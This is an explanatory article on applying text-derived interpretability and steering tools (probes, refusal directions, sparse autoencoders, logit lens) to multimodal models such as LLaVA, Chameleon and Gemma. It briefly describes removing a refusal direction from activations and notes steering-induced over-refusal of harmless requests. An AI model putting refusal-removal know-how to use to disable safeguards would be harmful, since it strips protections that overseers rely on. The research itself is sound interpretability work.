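# Applying text-derived interpretability and steering tools to multimodal models

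## What text-derived tools are and how a multimodal model takes in images and sound

A large language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have built tools that read these activations, for example to estimate whether a request is harmful, and tools that change them while the model runs to alter its answer. Most of these tools are text-derived, meaning that they were fitted using only text inputs. Researchers ran a collection of sentences through the model, recorded the activations, and fitted a classifier or a direction to them.

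Many models now also accept photographs, speech and video. These multimodal models are usually built around a language model that learned from text first, and its activations have the same number of entries whether the prompt is a sentence or a picture. Researchers can therefore apply a text-derived tool to a picture and always get a number, but they need experiments to tell whether the number means anything. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, because recording activations requires access to the weights.

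### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of two bottles of cleaning fluid and asks whether it is safe to mix them. The simplest model to follow is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA first passes the photograph to an image encoder called CLIP, a separately trained network that learned by matching pictures to captions. In the later LLaVA-1.5, CLIP takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels, cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch (*OnceSelect*, 2026).

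The language model, Vicuna-7B, works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. A small network called the projector makes the conversion. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$,

$$H_v = W Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's outputs and $H_v$ the converted vectors; LLaVA-1.5 has two layers there. Each converted vector is an image token. The name misleads a little, because a word token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and an image token in LLaVA can be any vector at all.

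The words of the question pass through an ordinary lookup table, and the model places the two sets of vectors in one sequence, $[v_1,\dots,v_{576},t_1,\dots,t_N]$. From there on a single stack of layers processes everything. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the step at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

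Here $a$ is the output of attention, the only component that moves information between positions, and $f$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running sum $h_i$ is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a vector that a researcher adds can still have an effect many layers later. After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary against the vector at the last position and uses those scores to choose the first word of the answer.

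Researchers read activations at two places along this route: the image-token positions (576 here), either individually or averaged, and the final prompt token, the last position before the answer begins. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in four LLaVA models and traced information from the image into the question tokens and then, in the higher layers, to the last position. Activations at the image tokens therefore reflect the picture, while those at the final prompt token reflect the whole request. The distinction is important for the cleaning fluids because the same photograph can accompany a worried question or a malicious one.

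"Final prompt token" is ambiguous because chat models wrap the user's words in template markers. It can mean the last word of the question or the last marker after it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that activations at the last word cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, and those at the last marker mainly by whether the model refuses. Models that write out their reasoning can also be probed during that reasoning, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages activations over the whole reasoning trace as well as over the template markers. A probe fitted at one of these positions may fail at another, even when the input is only text.

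Sound takes the same route with a different encoder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, cover all the cases with one expression,

$$e_m = \mathcal{P}_m(\mathcal{E}_m(x_m)),$$

in which $m$ is image, audio or video, $\mathcal{E}_m$ the encoder and $\mathcal{P}_m$ the projector; their examples include Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Speech thus reaches the language model as a series of continuous vectors, with no transcript in between. If the user speaks the question, the "last word" is itself an audio token, and only the template markers after it are text.

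### Three designs

LLaVA's training has two stages. In stage one, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 pictures with captions. In stage two they kept the encoder frozen and updated both $W$ and the language model, on 158,000 instruction examples for the chatbot version. The model keeps the causal mask of an ordinary language model, under which each position receives information only from earlier ones. With the image in front, the activations at the image tokens are identical whatever the question is. (Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of image and question during training, so it pays to check the actual prompt.)

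PaliGemma (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) has the same parts: an image encoder called SigLIP, a linear projector and the language model Gemma-2B. But it removes the causal mask over the image and the prompt, so only the answer tokens are limited to attending to earlier tokens. Image tokens can attend to the question, so an activation at an image token depends on both the image and the question. The first word of the question can also attend to the last, which never happened during Gemma's text training, so a tool built on Gemma has to work with an unfamiliar attention pattern even at word positions. Beyer and colleagues also trained every part of the model in the main multimodal stage, which used a billion examples. This gives the language model far more room to drift from its text-only original than LLaVA's training schedule does.

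*MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, explains that Chameleon's learned tokeniser turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and that one transformer predicts both image and text tokens. This is early fusion in the strict sense, with no separate encoder and projector feeding images into a finished language model. Chameleon's developers trained the transformer from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed data, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024). Because there is no earlier text-only model to borrow a text-derived tool from, a researcher has to fit the tool to Chameleon itself using text prompts, then try it on images in the same model.

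The label "early fusion" has since become looser. Qwen, the Alibaba model developer, advertises "early fusion training" on the model card of Qwen3.5-9B, but the same card lists a vision encoder. *More Than Seeing* (2026) trains models from scratch on continuous image patches and computes the loss on text tokens only, which fits neither LLaVA nor Chameleon. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a "mid-fusion" class for Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, in which image features enter at intermediate layers, though it still counts fusion through a vision encoder as the dominant approach to image understanding. Mid-fusion adds a term to the residual stream that no text prompt produces. For anyone applying a text-derived tool, the label matters less than whether image tokens are continuous, whether they can depend on the question, and whether the language model was trained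 before images were added.

### Four tools

Let $h$ be the activation at one chosen layer and position.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from $h$:

$$s = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate labelled examples. The user then picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which the probe flags the input. The safety probe in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is instead a small neural network fitted on vision-language safety data, so its success is not evidence about text-derived linear probes.

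A difference of means needs no classifier. It takes two sets of inputs, $D_+$ and $D_-$, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-} h(x).$$

When $D_+$ contains harmful requests and $D_-$ contains harmless ones, $r$ is the refusal direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used 128 requests of each kind, computed a candidate for every layer and every template position after the instruction, and kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off in validation. Other work sorts inputs by whether the model refused or accepted them, and also calls the result the refusal direction. Both methods sort requests the same way if the model refuses all the harmful ones and no others. They differ if the model complies with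 a harmful request, which is what people worry about with images.

Vector addition, or steering, changes the activation during the run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The steering vector $v$ may be a difference of means or the weights of a probe, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The formula doesn't specify where to add the vector. Arditi and colleagues add the refusal direction at one layer and at every position. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tune whether to add the vector to the image tokens, the text tokens or both. A related operation, $h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h$, removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction $r$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one.

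A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the whole activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Encoding and decoding are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero (some SAEs use a variant). Training penalises both the error $h-\hat h$ and the total size of $f$, so that most entries of $f$ end up at zero. The remaining ones are the active features, and people label each by looking at the text that excites it most. The dictionaries that Gan and colleagues use hold about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma-2 and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. One can read a feature through its entry in $f$ or steer with its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. SAEs are very costly to train, as Gan and colleagues stress, which is a good part of the appeal of reusing one on images.

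### Why transfer might work, and how it can fail

The case for transferring text-derived tools to images rests on the order of training. While LLaVA's language model is frozen, the projector can only succeed by producing vectors that layers trained on text already know how to use. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) criticizes this for forcing visual signals to conform to an existing language space. That constraint is a bottleneck for vision, but it helps text-derived tools. The projector's task may also be fairly easy. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of separately trained vision and language models agree approximately up to a rotation, which a single matrix can perform.

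This argument is weaker than it seems. Stage one rewards correct captions, but it does not require the image token for a bottle to resemble the word "bottle", and captions rarely call for a judgement of harm. The argument is probably stronger at the final prompt token, where, with or without a picture, the template marker is the same and the model has to choose the first word of its reply. It is weakest for models of the Chameleon type. Shared weights do not guarantee shared directions, as Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*.

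A text-derived tool may not transfer because nobody fitted it on the new inputs. Often the model's weights have changed too. Gan and colleagues take their vectors from the text-only language model and apply them after multimodal training has altered it, whereas Wang and colleagues compute a text refusal direction inside the multimodal model. A failure in Gan and colleagues' set-up could therefore come from the altered weights or from the images, while in Wang and colleagues' set-up only the images are new.

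The modality shift is the change in activations that comes from presenting an input as an image, audio or video instead of text. Suppose a harm probe gives $w^{\top}h+b = 2$ on harmful text and $-2$ on harmless text, with the threshold at zero. If images add the same vector $\delta$ to every activation (an offset), and $w^{\top}\delta = 3$, the scores become 5 and 1. The probe then flags every image, even though the harmful and harmless scores are still 4 apart. Subtracting the average image activation before applying the probe (re-centring) would fix this. It would not help if the gap between the classes had narrowed from 4 to almost nothing (shrinkage), or if the classes now differed along a direction other than $w$ (rotation). Offsets can also affect an SAE, because a constant shift can raise a feature above zero or keep it inactive on every image. Steering is less affected at the layer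 where the vector is added, because $\alpha v$ does not depend on $h$, but later layers may respond to it differently.

### What counts as transfer

A claim that a tool "works on images" can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The most basic is that the tool detects the right property. A text-derived harm probe that flags the photograph of cleaning fluids may be responding to the danger, to the bottles, or just to the input being a photograph. If all the harmful inputs in a test set have pictures and the harmless ones have none, a high score would not show which of these the probe detects.

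A direction can correlate with a property without the model using it, so whether intervening on the direction changes behaviour is a separate question. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds the weights of its probes back into the activations for this reason. Steering with a probe can fail, as in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), where raw colour probes fitted on images steered the Qwen and Gemma models to the intended colour only 3.7% of the time. An apparent success also needs checking, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb the output. The usual check is a matched random control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size.

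A steering tool should also be tested on inputs it isn't meant to affect. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, which would count as a success if only refusals were measured. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) therefore scores refusal, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) and accuracy together. Wu and colleagues try to avoid these side effects by steering only when their probe classifies an input as dangerous. If the probe misclassifies ordinary photographs, the model will refuse them, however good the steering method is.

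## How image tokens differ from text tokens inside the language model

An image token's vector has as many entries as a word token's, but the two may have little else in common. Before applying a text-derived tool to images, a researcher can check how much they differ. The usual checks are comparing the norms of the vectors, measuring how much each kind of token changes from layer to layer, and trying to decode the image tokens into words. These checks need no labelled examples of the property the tool is meant to detect, and a thousand images is plenty.

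In an early study, *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) kept language models of up to 7 billion parameters frozen, trained only the connection from an image, video or audio encoder, and recorded activations after every layer. In Vicuna-7B, the tokens of each modality formed a narrow cone, meaning that they pointed in much the same direction as one another, and that direction differed from the text's. Shukor and Cord also measured the cosine similarity between the average of an example's non-text tokens and the average of its caption's tokens, where 1 means the two averages point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was about 0.1 in the residual stream but reached 0.45 inside the layers, before their results join the residual stream. Most text-derived tools read the residual stream, where the two kinds of token are less alike.

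### Length

The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the norms of image tokens before and after the projector, using 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks. They compared these with the average norm of the word vectors in each model's lookup table.

| Model | Image, before projector | Image, after projector | Words | Ratio after projector |
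|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

LLaVA's projector makes the vectors longer. The other three models have normalisation layers in their projectors, but these evidently don't guarantee that image vectors match text vectors in length. Lengths also vary widely around the averages. For LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation after the projector is 45.6, larger than the mean, so some patches produce vectors many times longer than others.

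In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a more controlled setting. They joined three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) to three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the projector, on long image captions. Image token vectors were often ten to a hundred times longer than text token vectors. The longest exceeded 100,000 in some of the Llama and Qwen combinations but stayed around 1,000 in OLMo. In the longest vector from each combination, the extra length was spread over all of the roughly 4,000 entries, so clipping a few extreme entries would not bring these vectors down to text size.

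Multimodal training can also change the word vectors. Their average length is 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.80 in the text-only Qwen2.5, and the two markers that open and close an image now have the longest vectors in the embedding table. A tool built on the text-only model is therefore applied to slightly different word vectors in the multimodal one, even when the input contains no images.

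### Slow change from layer to layer

Li and colleagues argue that long vectors must change direction slowly, because of where current language models put their normalisation. Each block computes

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})).$$

The block $F$ receives a copy of $h$ rescaled to a standard length. Its output should then be about equally long whether the original $h$ was long or short. Call that length $C$, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the output and $h$. Adding the output turns $h$ by an angle $\theta$, where

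$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\phi = 90°$ and the LLaVA-1.5 lengths from the table, one block turns a typical word vector by 43° and a typical image token by 1.4°. *The Unseen Bias* calls this representational inertia.

The measurements mostly agree. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token and itself one layer later, and found it higher for image tokens than for text tokens in the models in the table. The difference was large in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and smaller in the models whose image tokens are closer to text tokens in length. They then trained LLaVA-style models with an extra normalisation layer after the projector, so that image tokens start at the same length as text tokens. The two kinds of token then changed at much more similar rates, which is decent evidence that length makes image tokens change more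 slowly in this design. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the extra layer raised the average benchmark score from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered one of the main image benchmarks by 1.2 points until they also rescaled the gradients.

Ovis 2.5 doesn't fit the argument well. It builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary whose entries have an average length of 64.0, compared with 1.38 for words. Since they are about 46 times longer, the image tokens should hardly turn at all, yet they change about as fast as the text tokens. Under the formula, that can only happen if the blocks write longer updates at image positions or write them at an angle that turns the tokens more. The derivation assumes that neither differs between image and text tokens. Researchers therefore have to measure speed separately instead of inferring it from length.

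*The Unseen Bias* also claims that the mismatch drives image and text representations apart and so weakens attention to the picture. This part of the theory is less convincing. It assumes that updates turn vectors in random directions, so that the expected cosine similarity between an image token and a text token shrinks at every layer by the factor $\cos\theta_{\text{image}}\cos\theta_{\text{text}}$. The proof that unequal angles are worse holds the product of their tangents fixed, but shortening the image tokens changes that product. The text angle stays at 43° while the image angle rises from 1.4° to 43°, which lowers the factor from 0.73 to 0.54. By the paper's own formula, the repair should therefore make the representations separate faster. The benchmark gains are real, but they need another explanation. The claimed separation also fits poorly with Shukor and Cord's finding that the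 closest matches between image and text tokens became more similar through the middle layers.

### What this does to a steering vector

A steering vector of length 0.5 might work well on text. Added at right angles, it turns a word vector of length 1.08 by 25°, but an image token of length 40 by only 0.7°. The next block normalises its input, so the steering barely changes what it receives from the image token. Turning the image token by 25° would require a strength $\alpha$ 37 times larger, and any word token that received the enlarged vector would lose most of its original content. An experimenter who finds that a text-derived vector has no effect at image positions may have used a strength suited only to words.

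Setting the dose relative to each token avoids this:

$$h' = h + \beta\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one and $\beta$ is the fraction of the token's own length to add. This also evens out the effect across patches, which matters in a model like LLaVA-1.5 where image tokens vary so much among themselves.

The figures of 37 and 66 apply at the input to the language model, but people usually steer in the middle layers, where text activations have grown. How much of the gap remains there depends on the model. Shukor and Cord found longer non-text tokens at every layer when they trained a separate connector for each dataset, but only in the early layers of a LLaVA-1.5 variant with a frozen language model. In the LLaVA-style baseline of Li and colleagues, the gap persisted through all the layers. The relevant lengths for steering are therefore those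 at the layer where the vector is added.

Other tools are also sensitive to activation length. If a linear probe's constant $b$ is zero, a word token that scores $w^{\top}h = 0.1$ gets an output of 0.52, close to undecided. An image token that points in exactly the same direction but is 37 times longer scores 3.7 and gets 0.98. Length also affects the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, which is one reason to check its reconstruction error on image tokens before trusting its features. Removing a direction from the activation is safer because it takes out the same proportion of a long vector as of a short one. The final prompt token is an ordinary template marker, and its activation isn't as long as those of image tokens, though a picture shifts it in other ways.

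### Decoding image tokens into words

Length says nothing about content. For that, the most common check is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To score its vocabulary after the last layer, a language model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for every entry. The logit lens applies the same operation to the activation at any position $i$ and any layer $\ell$,

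$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big),$$

and the entry with the highest probability is the reading. For the photograph of the cleaning fluids, one would take a patch on a bottle, go to layer 25, say, and look at whether "bottle" comes out on top. Nobody fits anything on images, so this is about the simplest text-derived tool there is. The normalisation also keeps the length of the image token from affecting the reading.

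Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried it on LLaVA 1.5. In the late layers, many image positions decoded to a word for what their patch showed, sometimes a rather specific one. A patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross". They then took 170 photographs containing fairly large objects and counted how many patches on the object had the object's class name as their top word. At the best layer for each photograph, the share averaged 23.7%, and that layer was typically around the 26th of 33. The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B gave 6.5%, again in the late layers. It is surprising that this works at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position.

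The 23.7% is hard to interpret because counting a correct but more specific word as a miss lowers it, while picking the best layer separately for each photograph raises it. The model gets an object's identity from its patches and their immediate neighbours, even where the logit lens doesn't produce the object's name. In a separate experiment on 4,318 photographs with smaller objects, Neo and colleagues replaced these patches, about 33 tokens out of 576, with an average image token. LLaVA then stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had previously named it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens.

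The lens can also return words that the model doesn't seem to use. Background patches in a picture of apples decoded to numbers, possibly the count of apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens too, neither the description nor the decoded numbers changed.

### A different comparison set

The logit lens compares activations from every layer with the same output vectors. Those vectors suit the last few layers, which produce the next word, but there is no particular reason they should suit layer 3. Krojer and colleagues also look for the closest match, but they compare the image token with stored activations of words in context. To collect these, they ran 2.99 million short captions through the language model and stored up to 20 activations for each vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. Given an image token, their method, LatentLens, finds the five stored activations with the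 highest cosine similarity and returns the words and the captions they came from. For example, a patch on a church tower can retrieve "clocks" as it occurs in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match may come from a different layer than the image token.

The researchers compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with EmbeddingLens, which matches image tokens against the word vectors in the model's input embedding table. For each token, GPT-5 was given the picture with the patch in a red box and the five best words from one lens. It judged the token interpretable if at least one word fitted the region, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84% of 1,020 hand-labelled cases.

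Across 15 models and all tested layers, LatentLens made an average of 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens. In the nine combinations with frozen language models, the logit lens made less than 25% of tokens interpretable in the lower layers. Its share rose to between 60% and 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models, but stayed low throughout in three of the Llama and Qwen combinations. The share for EmbeddingLens depended mostly on the language model. It was 34% to 62% in OLMo from the input onward, 20% to 50% in Llama, and under 20% in Qwen2. The share for LatentLens stayed between 60% and 85% at nearly every layer of nearly every combination.

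For four of these combinations, Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding in the manner of the logit lens. They fitted it on more than a million image tokens, so it is no longer a text-derived tool. The average shares of interpretable tokens were:

| Language model and encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
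| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B with DINOv2 | 77% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B with SigLIP | 62% | 7% | 9% |

Results varied more across six publicly released models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, but 55% to 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33% to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The other two lenses mostly scored between 11% and 35%, though EmbeddingLens reached 70% on Molmo-72B.

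### The tokens or the lens?

For the four combinations in the table, the tokens and the judge are the same in every column, so it is fairly clear that a jump from 7% to 62% or 77% comes from the lens. A low logit-lens score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that an image token lacks language-related content.

High LatentLens scores should also be discounted somewhat, because the test is generous. It allows five guesses, any of which may refer to something elsewhere in the picture. After 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, the judge still passed 12% of the tokens. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, the judge passed about 38%, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The two larger models score no higher than that, at 33%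 to 35%. Their image tokens may be less word-like, or short captions may be a poor comparison set for them.

The same experiment shows how much the content of an image token depends on training. Replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix or changing the random seed made almost no difference to the score, although only about half of the five nearest words stayed the same. Training on the top-or-bottom question instead of captioning left no overlap with the original nearest words. Captions mostly name visible things, and so do the words that LatentLens retrieves. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of those words, though the captions in the comparison set also favour nouns. These results don't show whether the token for a patch on a bottle of bleach carries anything like "dangerous".

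Even the text activation nearest to an image token can be far from it. At layer 16, the best cosine similarity between an image token and any stored text activation clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 for some tokens and 0.35 to 0.4 for others, at least in two of the combinations with CLIP. Even at 0.4, only 16% of the vector's squared length lies along its best match. The LatentLens result is therefore compatible with the separate cones that Shukor and Cord described, because an image token can be far from all text and still be nearer to "clocks" than to "grass". A text-derived direction might pick up the part that the image token shares with text, or it might respond to the much larger part that it doesn't share, and the similarity score isn't enough to determine which. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they retrieved are related to the model's answers.

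Image tokens at the input of the language model were most similar to text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, which bears directly on the choice of layer. All six released models showed some version of this pattern, probably because the image encoder has already combined information across the picture before the language model receives it. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) stopped LLaVA-1.5's image encoder at different depths and decoded the results with the logit lens at layer 25 of the language model. Words for colours and textures appeared first and peaked at about 15 encoder layers, and object names replaced them at greater depths. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also reports that image tokens have coherent neighbours from layer 0, whereas the neighbours of text tokens in early layers are mostly variant spellings and forms.

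In the frozen models, image tokens then changed little. Their cosine similarity to their own input was often above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. A probe fitted on text at layer 16 may therefore work on image tokens from much earlier layers, so it is worth trying there as well as at layer 16. But this depends on the design. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the jump was only to layer 4, and the similarity of image tokens to their input fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the depth of the model.

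### Models trained on images from the start

Early-fusion models such as Chameleon may behave differently. According to *MoMa*, Chameleon keeps its image codes in the same 65,536-entry embedding table as its words, so no projector can give them an unusual length. But there appear to be no published measurements of their lengths comparable to the table for LLaVA and Qwen, and no LatentLens score for any model of this type. Krojer and colleagues leave natively multimodal models to future work.

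The limited evidence suggests that a shared embedding table doesn't remove the difference between image and text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) fed 50 images through Chameleon-7B and Chameleon-30B and, at each layer, subtracted the average text activation from the average image activation. The resulting direction was stable when computed on separate halves of the data, and intervening on it affected spatial reasoning in both models.

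The logit lens gives a weaker signal in Chameleon than in LLaVA. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) summed the probabilities that the lens assigned to a caption's nouns at each patch. In both models, the correct caption scored higher than a caption from another picture. When the test used the label of the object in the patch instead, the difference was clear in LLaVA, but in Chameleon it appeared at only one middle layer and was not statistically significant. English words could still reliably steer Chameleon, so a weak logit lens signal doesn't prove that text-derived steering will fail.

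The most useful information about an image may also lie outside the image tokens. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) compared the activations at different image positions with the correct ImageNet labels. In LLaVA, information about the label was spread over the ordinary image tokens. In Chameleon-34B, the end-of-image marker carried it strongly at every layer, and most of the attention from text to image went to that marker and to the first and last image tokens. Averaging a probe's score over all the image tokens is therefore reasonable for LLaVA, which has 576, but in Chameleon, which has 1,024, it could obscure the signal from the position that matters most.

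## Reading images with sparse autoencoders trained on text

A researcher could learn more about an image token from a sparse autoencoder than from the logit lens or LatentLens, which return words close to the token. The autoencoder splits the token into features, and public labels for these features already exist for several open models. If an autoencoder trained on text also worked on images, a researcher could pick a patch in the photograph of the cleaning fluids, see which features are active and look up their labels, perhaps finding one about poisonous chemicals.

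### The result on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence that this can work is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that accepts images. The SAEs' training activations all came from text, but some of the features also fired on images of the things they represented in text.

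Templeton and colleagues describe four features in detail: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each one, they show text and images that activate it weakly and strongly. They picked these features because their meanings are easy to state, and they warn that the four do not represent the rest of the dictionary. To measure how well the labels fit, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each feature, but those activations all came from text. It's therefore unclear how often the bridge feature misses a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge or fires on a photograph of another bridge. They also state that many features respond to both text and images, but four hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate what percentage do.

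The conditions were also favourable, because the SAEs learned from the text activations of the same fine-tuned model that later received the images, so only the type of input changed. Outside researchers can't repeat the test because Claude's weights are closed. The result establishes that a dictionary learned from text can contain features that respond to images, and the work on open models examines how many do and in which layers.

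### Three measures of fit

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used three measures that later work has adopted. Suppose an image produces $N$ image tokens, and $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The reconstruction error is

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i^{\ell}-\hat h_i^{\ell}\rVert^2,$$

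where $\hat h_i^{\ell}$ is the version that the SAE rebuilds from its features. A high error means that the features leave out much of what is in the image tokens.

The share of features active is

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{N\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_i^{\ell}\rVert_0,$$

where $d$ is the size of the dictionary and $\lVert f\rVert_0$ counts the entries of $f$ that are not zero. Text tokens activate a small fraction of the dictionary. If an image token activates many times more, no short list of labels describes it, even when the reconstruction is good.

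The match rate tests the feature labels. It is the share of pictures for which GPT-4o judged that at least one of three labels strongly matched something in the picture. To choose the three features for each picture and layer, Venhoff and colleagues discarded features that fire on a large share of inputs, then took those that activated most strongly on any single image token.

These numbers have no obvious threshold for success, so Venhoff and colleagues compared them with the same numbers for text. They converted each example to a text-only prompt containing the answer, which includes the relevant facts about the picture, followed by the question.

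The extra length of image tokens affects two of the measures. The error grows with the square of the length, so a token 37 times as long as a word vector would have an error about 1,400 times larger even if the SAE rebuilt both equally well relative to their length. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations, as some later work does, removes most of this effect. Extra length can also lift more features above zero.

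The match rate is lenient in a different way. The judge could count the photograph of the cleaning fluids as a match because of one label about bottles, regardless of what the other 255 tokens contained or where in the picture the feature fired.

### Late fit in Gemma

Venhoff and colleagues connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B-it through a single trained matrix. Freezing the language model kept multimodal training from altering its weights, so they could use Gemma Scope, a published set of text-trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They computed the error and the share of active features on 5,000 examples, and the match rate on 1,000.

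In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and activated too many features, and the labels rarely fitted the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. The length of the activation vectors probably accounts for some of the early error, but it isn't obvious why length alone would produce wrong labels, so I would not expect normalising the error to eliminate the better fit in late layers entirely.

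Venhoff and colleagues paired each layer's image tokens with the SAE for the same layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens in early layers resemble text activations from the middle layers, so a middle-layer SAE might fit them better, which would be easy to test.

A late fit is also less useful than it sounds. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) set the residual stream to zero at every image token of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one layer at a time. In the early layers this ruined the model's descriptions. After layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence, presumably because the text positions already held most of what the model needed from the picture. If Gemma works similarly, its text SAEs only start to fit the image tokens after the model has largely finished using them.

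The frozen model is also rather weak, scoring 39.6 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model was trained on images. Models trained that way might fit text features earlier or later than this one.

### No fit in LLaMA

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on more models, again freezing the image encoder and the language model and training only a matrix between them. The language models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2 (trained on images without captions) and I-JEPA (trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image).

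Both Gemma models showed the same pattern, with the autoencoders fitting image tokens in the late layers. In LLaMA, reconstruction error on image tokens stayed high at every layer, the tokens activated too many features, and the match rate stayed low.

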